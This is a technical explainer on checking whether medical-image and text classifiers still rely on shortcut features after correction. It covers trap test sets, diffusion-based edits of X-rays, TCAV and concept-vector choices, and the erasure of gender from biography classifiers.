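The images in a trap set are real photographs, so they contain no marks from editing software. But testers have no matched pairs, so they cannot measure reliance on the artifacts directly. A reversed correlation also rewards overcorrection, as would a test set with rings only on harmless moles. A high score on a trap test is convincing only if the network also performs well on a test set where the artifacts have no correlation with the diagnosis.

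### What changed after 2020

A later study from the same group, *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022), reported more optimistic results. It varied how much the correlations between artifacts and diagnosis differed between the training and test images, on a scale from 0 (a random split) to 1. At 1, the correlation between rulers and melanoma was 0.35 in the training images and −0.34 in the test images.

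The training images were sorted by diagnosis and combination of artifacts, which gave more than 90 non-empty groups. The network was then trained with GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the group on which the network is currently doing worst. On the strongest trap test, this raised the AUC from 0.58 to 0.68. NoiseCrop, a further step applied only to the test images, fills everything outside the lesion with random noise and enlarges the lesion to fill the frame. With both methods, the AUC reached 0.74.

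The gain from GroupDRO is evidence that the network itself relies less on the artifacts. NoiseCrop removes most of the artifacts from the test images, so it can raise the score without changing the network. Even the uncorrected network's score rose from 0.58 to more than 0.72 on these images, which means that the artifacts had been overriding a good deal of what this heavily biased network had learned about lesions. Its reliance on artifacts was unchanged, and a clinic would have to apply NoiseCrop to every patient's photograph to get the benefit.

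The full-strength trap also fails to reverse the correlation for bandages, the best-known shortcut. The correlation between bandages and melanoma was −0.06 in the training images and −0.32 in the test images. Bandages therefore went with harmless moles in both sets, and more strongly in the test set, where a network that relies on bandages would benefit from doing so. This is probably because the sets can only be selected from existing photographs, and the archive has no malignant moles with bandages. The correlation for gel bubbles did not reverse either.

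On four other image collections, the gains were inconsistent. GroupDRO tended to help where the new images contained artifacts like those in the training data, such as dark corners, and gave no improvement on the atlas's dermatoscope images. Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to ignore a known set of artifacts without learning to use clinically meaningful features.

Testers who would rather erase artifacts than rearrange images can now guide an editing program with the masks published in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026). The masks mark the pixels that artifacts occupy in ISIC 2019 images. They cover dark borders in 9,187 images, rulers in 3,445 and ink in 621, as well as hair, but not bandages. The team drew the ink and border masks by hand. A network produced the hair and ruler masks, and people corrected them where necessary.

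### Erasing the disease and keeping the drain

Image editing can produce cases that an archive lacks. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used it to erase the disease from chest X-rays while leaving the shortcut in place. If a network still predicts a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) when only the chest drain remains, it must be relying on the drain. The usual test on matched pairs is read the opposite way: testers remove a shortcut such as a bandage, and the network's answer should stay the same because the diagnosis has not changed.

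The editor is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Pérez-García and colleagues trained theirs on 487,680 chest X-rays, each paired with a short text such as the conclusion of the radiologist's report. To edit an X-ray, the method adds noise to it in steps and records the information needed to undo each step exactly. It then runs the steps backwards with a new text, "No acute cardiopulmonary process", which radiologists commonly use to describe a normal X-ray.

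Left to itself, such a model has the same problem as the classifiers it is supposed to test. Its training images usually show drains together with pneumothorax, so when it removes one it tends to remove the other. An earlier editor that takes only a text instruction, LANCE, did exactly this. RadEdit prevents it with two masks. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the text (ε_c) and once without it (ε_u), and combines the predictions as

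ε = m_edit · [ε_u + 15(ε_c − ε_u)] + (1 − m_edit) · ε_u

The edit mask m_edit is 1 where the disease is and 0 elsewhere. Inside it, the method exaggerates the effect of the text fifteenfold, so that the disease disappears completely. Outside it, the text has no influence, but the model may still adjust the image slightly so that the edited area blends in. After each step the method restores whatever lies under the keep mask m_keep:

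x = m_keep · x̂ + (1 − m_keep) · x

Here x is the partly denoised image and x̂ is the noisy version of the original at the same step. For the pneumothorax test, the edit mask covered the collapsed area and the keep mask covered the drain. This requires that the two areas mostly don't overlap and that someone has outlined both.

Only 1% of the images in the data set show a chest drain without a pneumothorax, and the real test set contained 16 of them, so a single changed answer moves the accuracy by about six percentage points. Editing produced 628 such images.

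In a further experiment, on COVID-19, all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another, so a classifier could tell them apart by the field of view or by the letters that mark left and right. The researchers erased the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 positive X-rays and kept everything else. In both experiments they also tested a second, more robust classifier. The one for pneumothorax had learned to outline the collapse and the drain as well as to detect the disease, and the one for COVID-19 had been trained on positive and negative images from the same source.

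| Disease | Classifier | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Ordinary | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | More robust | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19 | Ordinary | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | More robust | 74.4% | 76.0% |

The ordinary pneumothorax classifier still reported a collapsed lung in 82% of the X-rays from which the editor had erased it. The robust COVID-19 classifier looks much worse than the ordinary one on real images, but it is clearly the better detector of disease.

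All the edited images are free of the disease, so a program that always answered "healthy" would score 100% on them. The right-hand column is therefore meaningful only when compared with the column to its left. The experiment shows that a drain can cause a false alarm, but it doesn't test whether the classifier would miss an untreated pneumothorax. That would require erasing the drain and leaving the collapsed lung in the image.

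### Checking the edits

Pérez-García and colleagues concede that a drop in accuracy after editing may reflect poor edits rather than a weakness that would show up in practice. Their main defence is that if the edited images were so odd that any network would fail on them, their robust classifiers should have failed too. The robust classifier's accuracy did not drop for COVID-19. It dropped 12 points for pneumothorax, which the researchers attribute to some remaining reliance on drains, though flawed edits would have the same effect. Either way, flaws that affect both classifiers equally could explain roughly 18 points of errors, far short of the ordinary classifier's 82. An earlier study with real X-rays had also found that pneumothorax classifiers do markedly worse on patients who have a drain and no pneumothorax. However, this defence needs a robust model for comparison, which people trying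 to correct a model often don't have.

An edit can go wrong because it removes too little. If half a ruler remains, a network that relies on rulers may give the same answer as before and appear not to need them. The error runs the other way when testers erase a disease, because if some of the collapse is still visible, "pneumothorax" is the right answer and the test counts it as wrong. Automatic masks make this more likely. The editor DiffEdit chooses its own mask, and on pneumothorax its masks often left out part of the collapse and included the drain. The hair detector behind the masks of Wegley and colleagues scored 98% accuracy per pixel on a related data set, but its outlines and the true ones shared only 65% of their combined area. (Most pixels aren't hair, which flatters the accuracy.)

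The obvious check is a separate detector for whatever the editor was meant to remove. *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models* (2025) describes a version for brain scans of stroke patients, in which the researchers subtract the edited scan from the original and see whether the difference picks out the stroke. Pérez-García and colleagues instead compare the edit with the text. A network that places X-rays and reports in a common space gives the change in the image, ΔI, and the change in the description, ΔT, and their score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

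S = (ΔI · ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖ ‖ΔT‖)

They discard images that score below 0.2. This catches edits that failed outright, but they warn that it misses subtler flaws and that the scoring network may have its own biases.

Even perfectly erasing a bandage from an image can leave clues that it was there. In the 2020 skin study, a network trained with lesions and backgrounds covered still grouped the images with bandages together, apparently because the lesion sits to the left in those images, and painting out the bandage would not move it.

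Other edits go wrong by adding something, such as a seam at the mask's edge or a patch of unnaturally smooth texture. Most recent validation work addresses this problem. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which calculates the distance between two sets of images from summaries of the features that a network extracts from them. *Falcon* (2026), a study of edited X-rays, reports a version of this distance together with the jump in brightness at the mask's border. The distance was 4.1 between two sets of real X-rays, 6.7 between real and edited X-rays, and 32.7 between real X-rays and ones with a blank hole. The brightness jump was 0.031 in real images, 0.061 in edited ones and 0.486 around the hole. The edits are evidently far better than a blank hole, but that is a weak baseline, and the brightness jump at their borders is still about twice that in real images.

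Human ratings of edited images also need a baseline. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), radiologists rated the realism of real mammograms and of mammograms from which an editing model had removed the lesion. Both kinds mostly received 2 or 3 out of 5, with the edited ones slightly lower. Without the ratings of real images, the model would have looked much worse than it was.

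Neither radiologists nor average distances can rule out a trace that only the classifier detects. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) therefore measures the distance with the classifier's own features, so that only differences the classifier can register count. This method still compares whole collections of images, so it can miss a few bad edits among good ones. A more direct test is a sham edit, which applies the same editor to a part of the image without the artifact to see whether the classifier's answer changes. The artificial-skin control of Nauta and colleagues served a similar purpose.

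The hardest failure to detect is an edit that alters core features. The LANCE editor shifted the outline of the lungs when it added fluid to them. Pérez-García and colleagues measured this by running a good lung-outlining network on the edited X-rays and comparing its outlines with those drawn on the originals. The overlap (1 is a perfect match) was 0.955 on unedited images, 0.939 after RadEdit and at most 0.801 after LANCE. The brain-scan study similarly uses a standard segmentation program to compare the anatomy before and after editing. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) examines whether an edited photograph of the retina still belongs to the same person.

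These checks test whether the editor left the rest of the image alone, but they reveal little about what it painted in place of the artifact. As Pahde and colleagues point out, artifacts can overlap regions that matter for the diagnosis, and no photograph shows the skin that a hair covered. Testers can get around this with artificial cases. The brain-scan researchers add synthetic disease to healthy scans, remove it, and compare the result with the healthy original. The same method would work for artifacts if testers drew a ruler across a clean image of a mole, had the editor erase it, and checked whether the mole's border was intact.

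The model under test should also not guide the image edits. *FiRe* (2026) edits pacemakers out of chest X-rays, among other tasks, and keeps the earliest version of the image for which the classifier gives the target answer. The changes are therefore small and realistic. But if the same classifier is then tested on these images, its answer is guaranteed to change, and an edit that stops early may leave part of the pacemaker in place.

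### Removing cues from text

In text, a short program can often check whether a cue has been removed. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) applied this approach in *UNMASK* to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, negation words such as "never" are associated with contradiction, and words shared by both sentences with implication. A large language model proposed hundreds of such cues, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences, and statistical filtering reduced them to ten.

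Like a trap set, the first test used sentence pairs in which a cue and the correct label disagree, such as pairs with a negation word and no contradiction. It checked whether the model gave the cue's label more often than when the cue was absent. Both models passed for all ten cues.

GPT-4o then rewrote sentences to remove the cue without changing the relation between them. The line of code confirmed that the cue was gone, and another language model judged the relation without seeing the original label. Removing negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points on average. This stricter test confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, so testing only the disagreeing cases would have overstated what RoBERTa relies on.

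One cue, "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, failed on both models despite having the strongest association with its label. Its average effect was 7.4 points, close to that of the negation words. However, the test used only 27 sentence pairs, too few to detect an effect of that size reliably, so it is safer to call the result inconclusive than to say the models ignore the cue. When several cues occurred together, the rewriting also removed them all at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each.

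A human reviewer checked 100 of the accepted rewrites. The cue was gone from 98, and the correct label still applied to 94. Error rates this clear are hard to get for images.

Ravuru and Srivastava also reused the rewritten sentences to test a correction. After last-layer retraining, removing the cues changed BERT's predictions 62% less than before, so more than a third of the measured reliance remained. Accuracy on the worst group, neutral sentence pairs that contain a negation word, fell from 62% to 38%. Some of the apparent drop in reliance may have come from the model becoming less confident overall, since flatter probabilities change less whatever the cause.

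## The bandage direction in a skin-lesion network: sensitivity left after correction

Editing the test images measures an artifact's effect on a network's output. A correction made through the network's activations is also meant to stop the score from changing when the activations move in the artifact's direction. Testers can check this by measuring the sensitivity again after the correction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) did so in *Navigating Neural Space*, using both planted artifacts and the real bandages in ISIC2019. The result depends heavily on how one estimates the artifact's direction, and the usual estimate can be badly wrong.

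They trained three standard image networks (VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0) and corrected each with the concept penalty, which penalises sensitivity along the concept activation vector (CAV).

### The TCAV score

As before, *a* is the vector of activations at one layer, *f* is the head that turns it into a score, and *v* is the CAV. The sensitivity for an image *x* is the directional derivative of the score along *v*:

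S(x) = ∇f(a(x)) · v

If S(x) = −2, moving the activations by 0.01 along *v* lowers the score by about 0.02. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of images containing the concept that have a positive S(x). If S(x) is positive for 30 of 200 bandaged images, the TCAV score is 0.15.

A TCAV score of 0.5 means that moving towards "bandage" raises the class score as often as it lowers it, which testers read as no consistent effect. The deviation |TCAV − 0.5| ranges from 0 to 0.5 and is 0.35 in the example. It would also be 0.35 if 170 of the 200 images had a positive sensitivity, so the deviation does not show whether bandages raise or lower the class score.

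### Why the same CAV cannot test the correction

Suppose the correction is the projection from the first section, h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z), with *v* scaled to length one. Move the activations any distance ε along *v* and apply it:

h(a + εv) = a + εv − v vᵀ(a + εv − z)

= a − v vᵀ(a − z) + εv − εv(vᵀv)

= h(a)

The last two terms cancel because vᵀv = 1, so the head receives the same input whatever ε is. The corrected network's derivative along *v* is therefore zero for every image.

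This derivation holds for any direction *v*, whether or not it has anything to do with bandages. Projecting out a random direction would also make the sensitivity along it zero, and the network could go on using bandages as before. Re-testing with the same CAV therefore only confirms that the projection was implemented correctly. The test is nearly as circular for the concept penalty, which trains the network to make this derivative small.

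Pahde and colleagues avoid this by taking the direction from pairs of images. For each test image they compute the activations with and without the artifact and subtract:

dᵢ = a(xᵢ with artifact) − a(xᵢ)

They then calculate the TCAV score by replacing *v* with each image's own dᵢ, which they call the ground-truth direction. The correction did not use dᵢ, so a corrected network can fail this test.

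For planted artifacts, the pair is easy to make because the program that added the artifact to the training images can add it to any test image. For bandages, the researchers cut them out of real photographs and pasted them onto other images, using automatically estimated masks that they concede are error-prone. A pasted object may also hide part of the image. In an example from Bareeva and colleagues, a green box covers a synthetic bird's beak, so the difference in activations reflects both the box and the missing beak. They average over many pairs to reduce this problem, but a score that uses each pair separately doesn't benefit from averaging.

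### Classifier CAVs and pattern CAVs

The CAV used for the correction may also point in the wrong direction. The usual CAV is a linear classifier's weight vector, and the weights that best separate two groups need not point from one group to the other.

Suppose a layer has only two units. A bandage raises unit 1 by 1 and leaves unit 2 unchanged, so the true direction is (1, 0). Bright skin raises both units together, whether or not there is a bandage, and each unit has a little independent noise. A classifier that uses only unit 1 will often mistake bright skin for a bandage. It does better if it subtracts most of unit 2 to cancel the brightness. With a brightness variance of 0.5 in each unit and a noise variance of 0.1, the formula that Pahde and colleagues derive for this kind of case gives weights in the ratio 6 to −5, a direction about 40° from the true one.

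If the head computes 5 × unit 1 + 6 × unit 2, a bandage raises the score by 5, so the network relies on it. But the sensitivity along (6, −5) is 5 × 6 − 6 × 5 = 0. A concept penalty based on this CAV would be zero, and projecting the CAV out would not change any score. The opposite error is also possible. A head that reads only unit 2 does not respond to bandages, but its sensitivity along (6, −5) is negative for every image, which gives the maximum deviation of 0.5.

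The pattern CAV solves this problem because it comes from predicting each unit's activation from the label, whereas the classifier predicts the label from the activations. When the label is "bandage" or "no bandage", the pattern CAV is the average activation of the images with bandages minus the average activation of those without. In the example, brightness averages out, so the pattern CAV is (1, 0).

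The pattern CAV also scales correctly with the activations. If one unit's values are 1,000 times larger, the bandage's effect on that unit and the unit's entry in the pattern CAV are both 1,000 times larger, whereas the corresponding weight in an ordinary logistic regression is 1,000 times smaller. Rescaling the activations first improves the classifier CAVs, but the pattern CAV still matched the true direction better in the researchers' tests.

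They also checked whether the TCAV score could detect reliance that was certainly there. They drew ten classes of cartoon birds, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and chose the other parts at random. A network can only classify these birds by using the defining part, so the deviation should be 0.5. With pattern CAVs it was 0.5 for all three networks. With classifier CAVs it was lower for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, and in some wing images from VGG16, noise in the CAV made a defining wing appear to count against its own class. This is good evidence that the score can detect complete reliance if the direction is right, but a corrected network usually relies on the artifact only partly.

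Averaging removes only features that are unrelated to the artifact in the example images. If the moles beside bandages happen to be smaller than the others, the pattern CAV will also partly encode small mole size. Using pairs of images showing the same mole with and without a bandage avoids this.

Classifier CAVs are still better for detecting an artifact, since that is what the classifier learns to do. The results of Bareeva and colleagues show how different the two tasks are. In ResNet18, a linear classifier recognised bandages with 95.9% accuracy on held-out images, but the classifier CAV from the archive images had a cosine of only 0.156 with the actual change in activations when a bandage was added. (The cosine is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.)

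### How much of the bandage survives a projection

The cosine also determines how much of an artifact's effect on the activations a projection can remove. Let *s* be the shift that adding a bandage causes, and let *c* be its cosine with *v*. After projection, what is left of the shift is

h(a + s) − h(a) = s − v(vᵀs)

The removed part has length |c|‖s‖ and is at right angles to the remainder, so by Pythagoras the remainder has length √(1 − c²) ‖s‖.

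The cosine has to be very high before this becomes small. Even at 0.9, 44% of the length remains. Bareeva and colleagues measured the average cosine between pattern CAVs and the actual shifts, both for CAVs computed from pairs of images and for CAVs computed from ordinary images in the data set. The surviving fractions below follow from the formula:

| Artifact | Network | Cosine, CAV from pairs | Fraction surviving | Cosine, CAV from data set | Fraction surviving |
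|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green box beside synthetic birds | ResNet18 | 0.824 | 0.57 | 0.563 | 0.83 |
| Reflection on skin | ResNet18 | 0.617 | 0.79 | 0.469 | 0.88 |
| Bandage | ResNet18 | 0.406 | 0.91 | 0.166 | 0.99 |
| Bandage | VGG16 | 0.588 | 0.81 | 0.482 | 0.88 |
| Bandage | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.454 | 0.89 | −0.077 | 1.00 |

With the better CAV, projection would leave about 79% of the length of the shift that a reflection causes and 57% for a green box. Bandages look even worse, because in EfficientNet-B0 the pattern CAV computed from the archive's own images was nearly perpendicular to the shift that a bandage causes.

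These fractions are only illustrations, because the cosines are averages over many images. If half the shifts lined up perfectly with the CAV and the other half had a cosine of 0.234, the average cosine would still be 0.617, but the average surviving fraction would be 0.49. Because √(1 − c²) is concave, the fraction computed from an average cosine is always at least as large as the true average fraction.

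The length of the shift that remains after correction also doesn't measure how much the network still relies on the bandage. The head may be insensitive to the remaining shift, or more sensitive to it than to the part removed. Some of the measured shift may also occur because the pasted bandage hides skin.

Still, the low cosines for pairs suggest a problem that a better estimate won't fix. A pattern CAV computed from pairs is the average of the individual shifts. If its cosine with a typical shift is only about 0.4, different bandages must move the activations in quite different directions, and no single direction could capture most of them. Bareeva and colleagues likewise conclude that suppressing one direction may not be enough.

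### What the penalty achieved

In one of the planted tests, Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to 1% of the melanomas in ISIC2019. In another, they used 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which the networks had to sort into five age groups, and brightened 20% of the X-rays in one group. They applied the concept penalty with four kinds of classifier CAV and with the pattern CAV, and calculated the deviation with the ground-truth directions. These are the results for VGG16:

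| CAV used in the penalty | Brightness: clean accuracy | Injected accuracy | Deviation | Timestamp: clean accuracy | Injected accuracy | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Lasso | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Ridge regression | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
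| Support vector machine | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Pattern | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The pattern CAV was the best choice for this network. On timestamped images it raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.69, while the best classifier CAV reached 0.37. It was also the only CAV that nearly closed the gap for brightness without lowering accuracy on normal X-rays. The support vector machine, the most common choice for CAVs, closed the gap too, but it lowered that accuracy from 0.78 to 0.69.

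The deviations separate the networks much less clearly. After the timestamp correction, the support vector machine and the pattern CAV both have a deviation of 0.10, although one network classifies 36% of the timestamped images correctly and the other 69%. Logistic regression has the lowest deviation, 0.07, with 37% accuracy. The standard errors are about 0.02, so the difference between 0.07 and 0.10 may be noise, but a useful measure should not give these three networks such similar values.

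Results for the other networks were mixed. In ResNet18, the pattern CAV raised accuracy on timestamped images from 0.54 to 0.73 but lowered clean accuracy from 0.84 to 0.76. On brightened X-rays, logistic regression did better than the pattern CAV (0.74 against 0.67). Pahde and colleagues suspect that useful signals in ResNet18 correlate with the brightness direction. EfficientNet-B0 improved least. Its accuracy on timestamped images rose only from 0.55 to 0.61 and the deviation fell only from 0.39 to 0.38, so for this network, at least, both measures indicate that the correction mostly failed.

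The bandage results are less encouraging. Pasting bandages onto the test images lowered the accuracy of the uncorrected VGG16 from 0.83 to 0.75. Correction with the pattern CAV recovered about half of this loss, raising accuracy to 0.79, and the support vector machine raised it to 0.78. The two methods differed more in the share of attribution that fell on the bandage, which dropped from 0.51 before correction to 0.46 with the support vector machine and 0.31 with the pattern CAV.

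In ResNet18, accuracy on bandaged images was 0.79 both before and after the correction, whichever CAV the researchers used. The deviation was 0.47 before and 0.46 or 0.47 after, so a bandage still pushed the class score in the same direction in nearly all the images. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty on a validation set. For bandages in ResNet18, they chose a value at or near the lowest they tried, at least 10,000 times weaker than the penalty for timestamps with the pattern CAV. A penalty that weak may not have changed the network much.

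A falling deviation can be misleading. On EfficientNet-B0, the pattern CAV cut the deviation from 0.20 to 0.14, but accuracy fell by three points on both clean images (0.87 to 0.84) and bandaged ones (0.82 to 0.79), so the gap between them was still five points.

Pahde and colleagues attribute the small effects in ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 to the bandages' weak influence on these networks before correction. That is plausible for overall accuracy, but this measure combines melanomas with harmless moles. A bandage pushes the network towards the right answer on a harmless mole, which can hide the melanomas that bandages cause it to miss. Measuring accuracy on bandaged melanomas alone would have tested the explanation.

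### What the score leaves out

Because the TCAV score ignores the sizes of the derivatives, it can miss a real improvement. If a correction made every derivative 100 times smaller without changing any signs, the score would stay the same despite the 99% drop in sensitivity. If a bandage strongly raised the network's score for half the images and strongly lowered it for the other half, the deviation would be zero. Comparing deviations between networks is therefore risky. A timestamp lowered the uncorrected VGG16's accuracy by 54 points with a deviation of 0.14, while bandages lowered ResNet18's accuracy by only five points with a deviation of 0.47.

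The derivative can also miss a drop farther along the shift. Suppose a network's score stays level until the activations have moved halfway along the bandage shift, drops by 3 points, and then levels off. The derivative is zero at both ends, with no bandage and with a complete one, but adding the bandage still lowers the score by 3 points. Taking the direction from pairs does not fix this, because the sensitivity measure still uses only the slope at one end.

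Anyone who has the pairs can measure the whole change directly as f(a(x with artifact)) − f(a(x)), which includes both its size and any sudden drops. The derivative is then useful mainly for seeing how the response differs between layers. A low TCAV deviation at one layer doesn't guarantee a low one at another, because the same bandage shifts the activations differently at each layer and a different head turns that shift into a score. Pahde and colleagues corrected VGG16 after the eleventh of its 13 convolutional layers for the planted artifacts and after the twelfth for bandages. When they repeated the planted-artifact experiments at every layer, the pattern CAV's advantage was consistent only in layers near the output.

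Finally, the TCAV score needs a rule for derivatives that are exactly zero. *Navigating Neural Space* counts only images whose sensitivity is greater than zero, so a network that ignores the artifact completely would get a score of 0 and a deviation of 0.5, the worst possible result. Yet for a simple two-dimensional example with a derivative of exactly zero, the paper gives an expected score of 0.5, which does not follow from its formula.

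This matters most for projection, where the derivative along the CAV is zero by construction. In their 2025 medical study, Pahde and colleagues report deviations of 0.07, 0.11 and 0.30 after projecting out rings, timestamps and brightness, and they say the score uses the artifact's CAV. Differentiating the projected network along that CAV should have given a deviation of either 0.5 or 0, depending on how zeros are counted. The values in between suggest that the researchers used another direction, such as one from pairs, or left the projection out of the derivative. Rounding errors could also explain these values, because a computer rarely gets exactly zero and the sign of what remains is meaningless. Counting an exact zero as half a positive would give a deviation of 0 to a network that ignores the artifact, and reporting the average size of the derivatives alongside the score would show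 when the signs came only from rounding.

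## Gender in occupational biographies: information that remains and information that is used

After a correction, testers can also check whether the network's activations still contain the artifact by training a probe (a small classifier) to detect it. Several research groups have done this on the same text task, predicting a person's occupation from a short biography without using gender.

De-Arteaga and colleagues scraped the biographies from the web in 2019 and labelled each with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations. Some occupations have far more women than others, so gender helps a classifier guess the occupation. Gender is the shortcut, and the words that describe the person's work are the core features. Names and pronouns are the most visible signs of gender, but men's and women's biographies also differ in subtler wording.

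The usual measure of the problem is the true positive rate gap. For one occupation, this is the difference between the shares of its men and its women whom the classifier identifies correctly. If it recognises 90% of male surgeons and 75% of female ones, the gap is 0.15. Researchers combine the gaps for the 28 occupations into one figure by taking the square root of the average squared gap, so that gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out.

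The gap is only an indirect measure of reliance on gender. Male and female surgeons may write about different parts of their work, so a classifier that ignored gender could still do better on one group. A direct test would change the name and pronouns in a biography and compare the classifier's answers before and after.

Deleting the obvious gender cues from biographies does not eliminate a classifier's gender gap. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.896 between one classifier's gender gap in an occupation and the share of women in it. De-Arteaga and colleagues had still found a correlation of 0.71 after deleting every name and pronoun.

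### Two ways a probe can mislead

A network can't use information that its activations don't contain, so if no probe can recover gender from them, the network isn't using gender. This makes probes appealing as a test, but testers can try only some of the possible probes, and the ones they try may miss gender information that is present. The network may also ignore gender information that a probe can recover.

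A concept can be decodable from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, *m* for evidence about the occupation and *p* for evidence about gender, and the head computes its score from *m* alone. A probe can recover gender perfectly from *p*, but changing *p* never changes the score. Last-layer retraining is meant to produce this state, so a test that required low decodability would reject a correction that had worked.

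A model can also use a concept that a linear probe cannot detect. Suppose women's activations lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates women from men, so a linear probe learns nothing. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and later nonlinear layers can compute something like it.

The right target accuracy for a gender probe is unclear. If 80% of nurses and 20% of professors are women, a probe can predict gender with 80% accuracy from a network that encodes only the occupation. An accuracy of 50% would therefore mean the correction had removed or distorted some information about the occupation.

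### Null-space projection

Ravfogel and colleagues train a linear probe to predict gender from the activations, then project out its weight vector *w*, much as in the projection correction for bandages. The projected activations lie in the null space of *w*, the set of vectors that the probe scores as zero. The first probe can no longer predict gender from them, but a new one usually can, using another direction. So they train a second probe on the projected activations, project out its direction as well, and repeat until a new linear probe does no better than always guessing the larger group. Then they refit the last layer on the projected activations.

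For the biographies, they refined the method by training each probe on a single randomly chosen occupation, because gender may be undetectable in the activations across the whole data set but still detectable among nurses, for example.

The researchers tried three ways of turning a biography into numbers: word counts, sums of word vectors, and the output of the language model BERT. They trained 100, 150 and 300 probes respectively. The table also includes the results for LEACE, a later method, on BERT:

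| Method | Input | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection | Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Null-space projection | Word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| Null-space projection | BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE | BERT | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, classifier refitted | BERT | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

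With BERT, null-space projection roughly halved the gender gap and lowered accuracy by nearly six points. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.883 to 0.470, so the classifier's errors were still related to gender to a fair degree.

In a separate experiment on single words, Ravfogel and colleagues took the word vectors that leaned most towards "he" or "she" and ran 35 rounds of projection. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, also nonlinear, did no better than chance, so anyone who had tested only with it would have concluded that gender was gone.

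The same experiment shows that a concept can occupy many directions. Ten rounds of projection lowered the linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%. Removing ten hand-chosen directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7%.

### Erasure in one step

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replace the repeated probes with a formula. They first prove that linear probes fail when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. A linear probe's average score for women equals its score for women's average activation. Because the standard training losses are convex, the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. So if women and men have the same average activation, no linear probe can have a lower loss than a rule that gives everyone the same score. They also prove the converse, that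 some linear probe can do better than this rule whenever the averages differ.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while moving the activations as little as possible. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

Here δ is the difference between the average activations for women and men, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The fraction is a single number that estimates how far *x* leans towards "woman", measured along Σ⁻¹δ, the sort of direction a linear classifier learns. The subtraction is along δ, the pattern CAV from the skin-lesion experiments. Measuring along one direction and subtracting along the other fits the results for the two kinds of CAV.

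On the biographies, LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear probes for gender to chance. Occupation accuracy fell by only two points, and the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, presumably with the occupation classifier fitted before the erasure. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted that classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. Both classifiers received the same activations, and probe accuracy depends only on the activations, so it can't distinguish between classifiers that use them differently.

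A small example shows how a gap can survive the erasure. Let *m* be 1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and let *p* be 1 for women and −1 for men. Suppose that 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are professors, with equal numbers of each gender. Applying the formula turns *m* into *m* − 0.6*p* and sets *p* to zero. The new values are:

- male nurses: 1.6
- female nurses: 0.4
- male professors: −0.4
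- female professors: −1.6

The averages for women and men are both zero, as LEACE guarantees, so a logistic regression could not use the value to predict gender. But among nurses, the value now reveals gender completely. An occupation classifier that used only *m* used to give male and female nurses the same score, and now it scores the men much higher. If its threshold were 0.5 instead of 0, it would miss every female nurse.

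*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes equal averages over everyone from equal averages within each task class. LEACE guarantees only the first. The paper also notes that a linear score can still carry information about the ranking of individuals when the averages are equal. In the example, a randomly chosen woman has a higher value than a randomly chosen man 64% of the time, and the rule "above zero means woman" is right for 80% of people, although no probe trained in the usual way would find that rule.

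### Why a probe for gender also learns occupation

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trace the problem to the probe itself. It was already clear that a probe will use occupation features if they help it predict gender. Kumar et al. prove that it can use them even when they add nothing to its accuracy.

The setup favors the probe because the activations keep occupation and gender features in separate coordinates, and the gender features alone separate women from men without error. The only complication is that occupation also predicts gender among the people closest to the probe's boundary.

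When the data allow perfect accuracy, many boundaries achieve it. Training tends towards the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Support vector machines are designed to find this boundary, and logistic regression approaches it if trained long enough.

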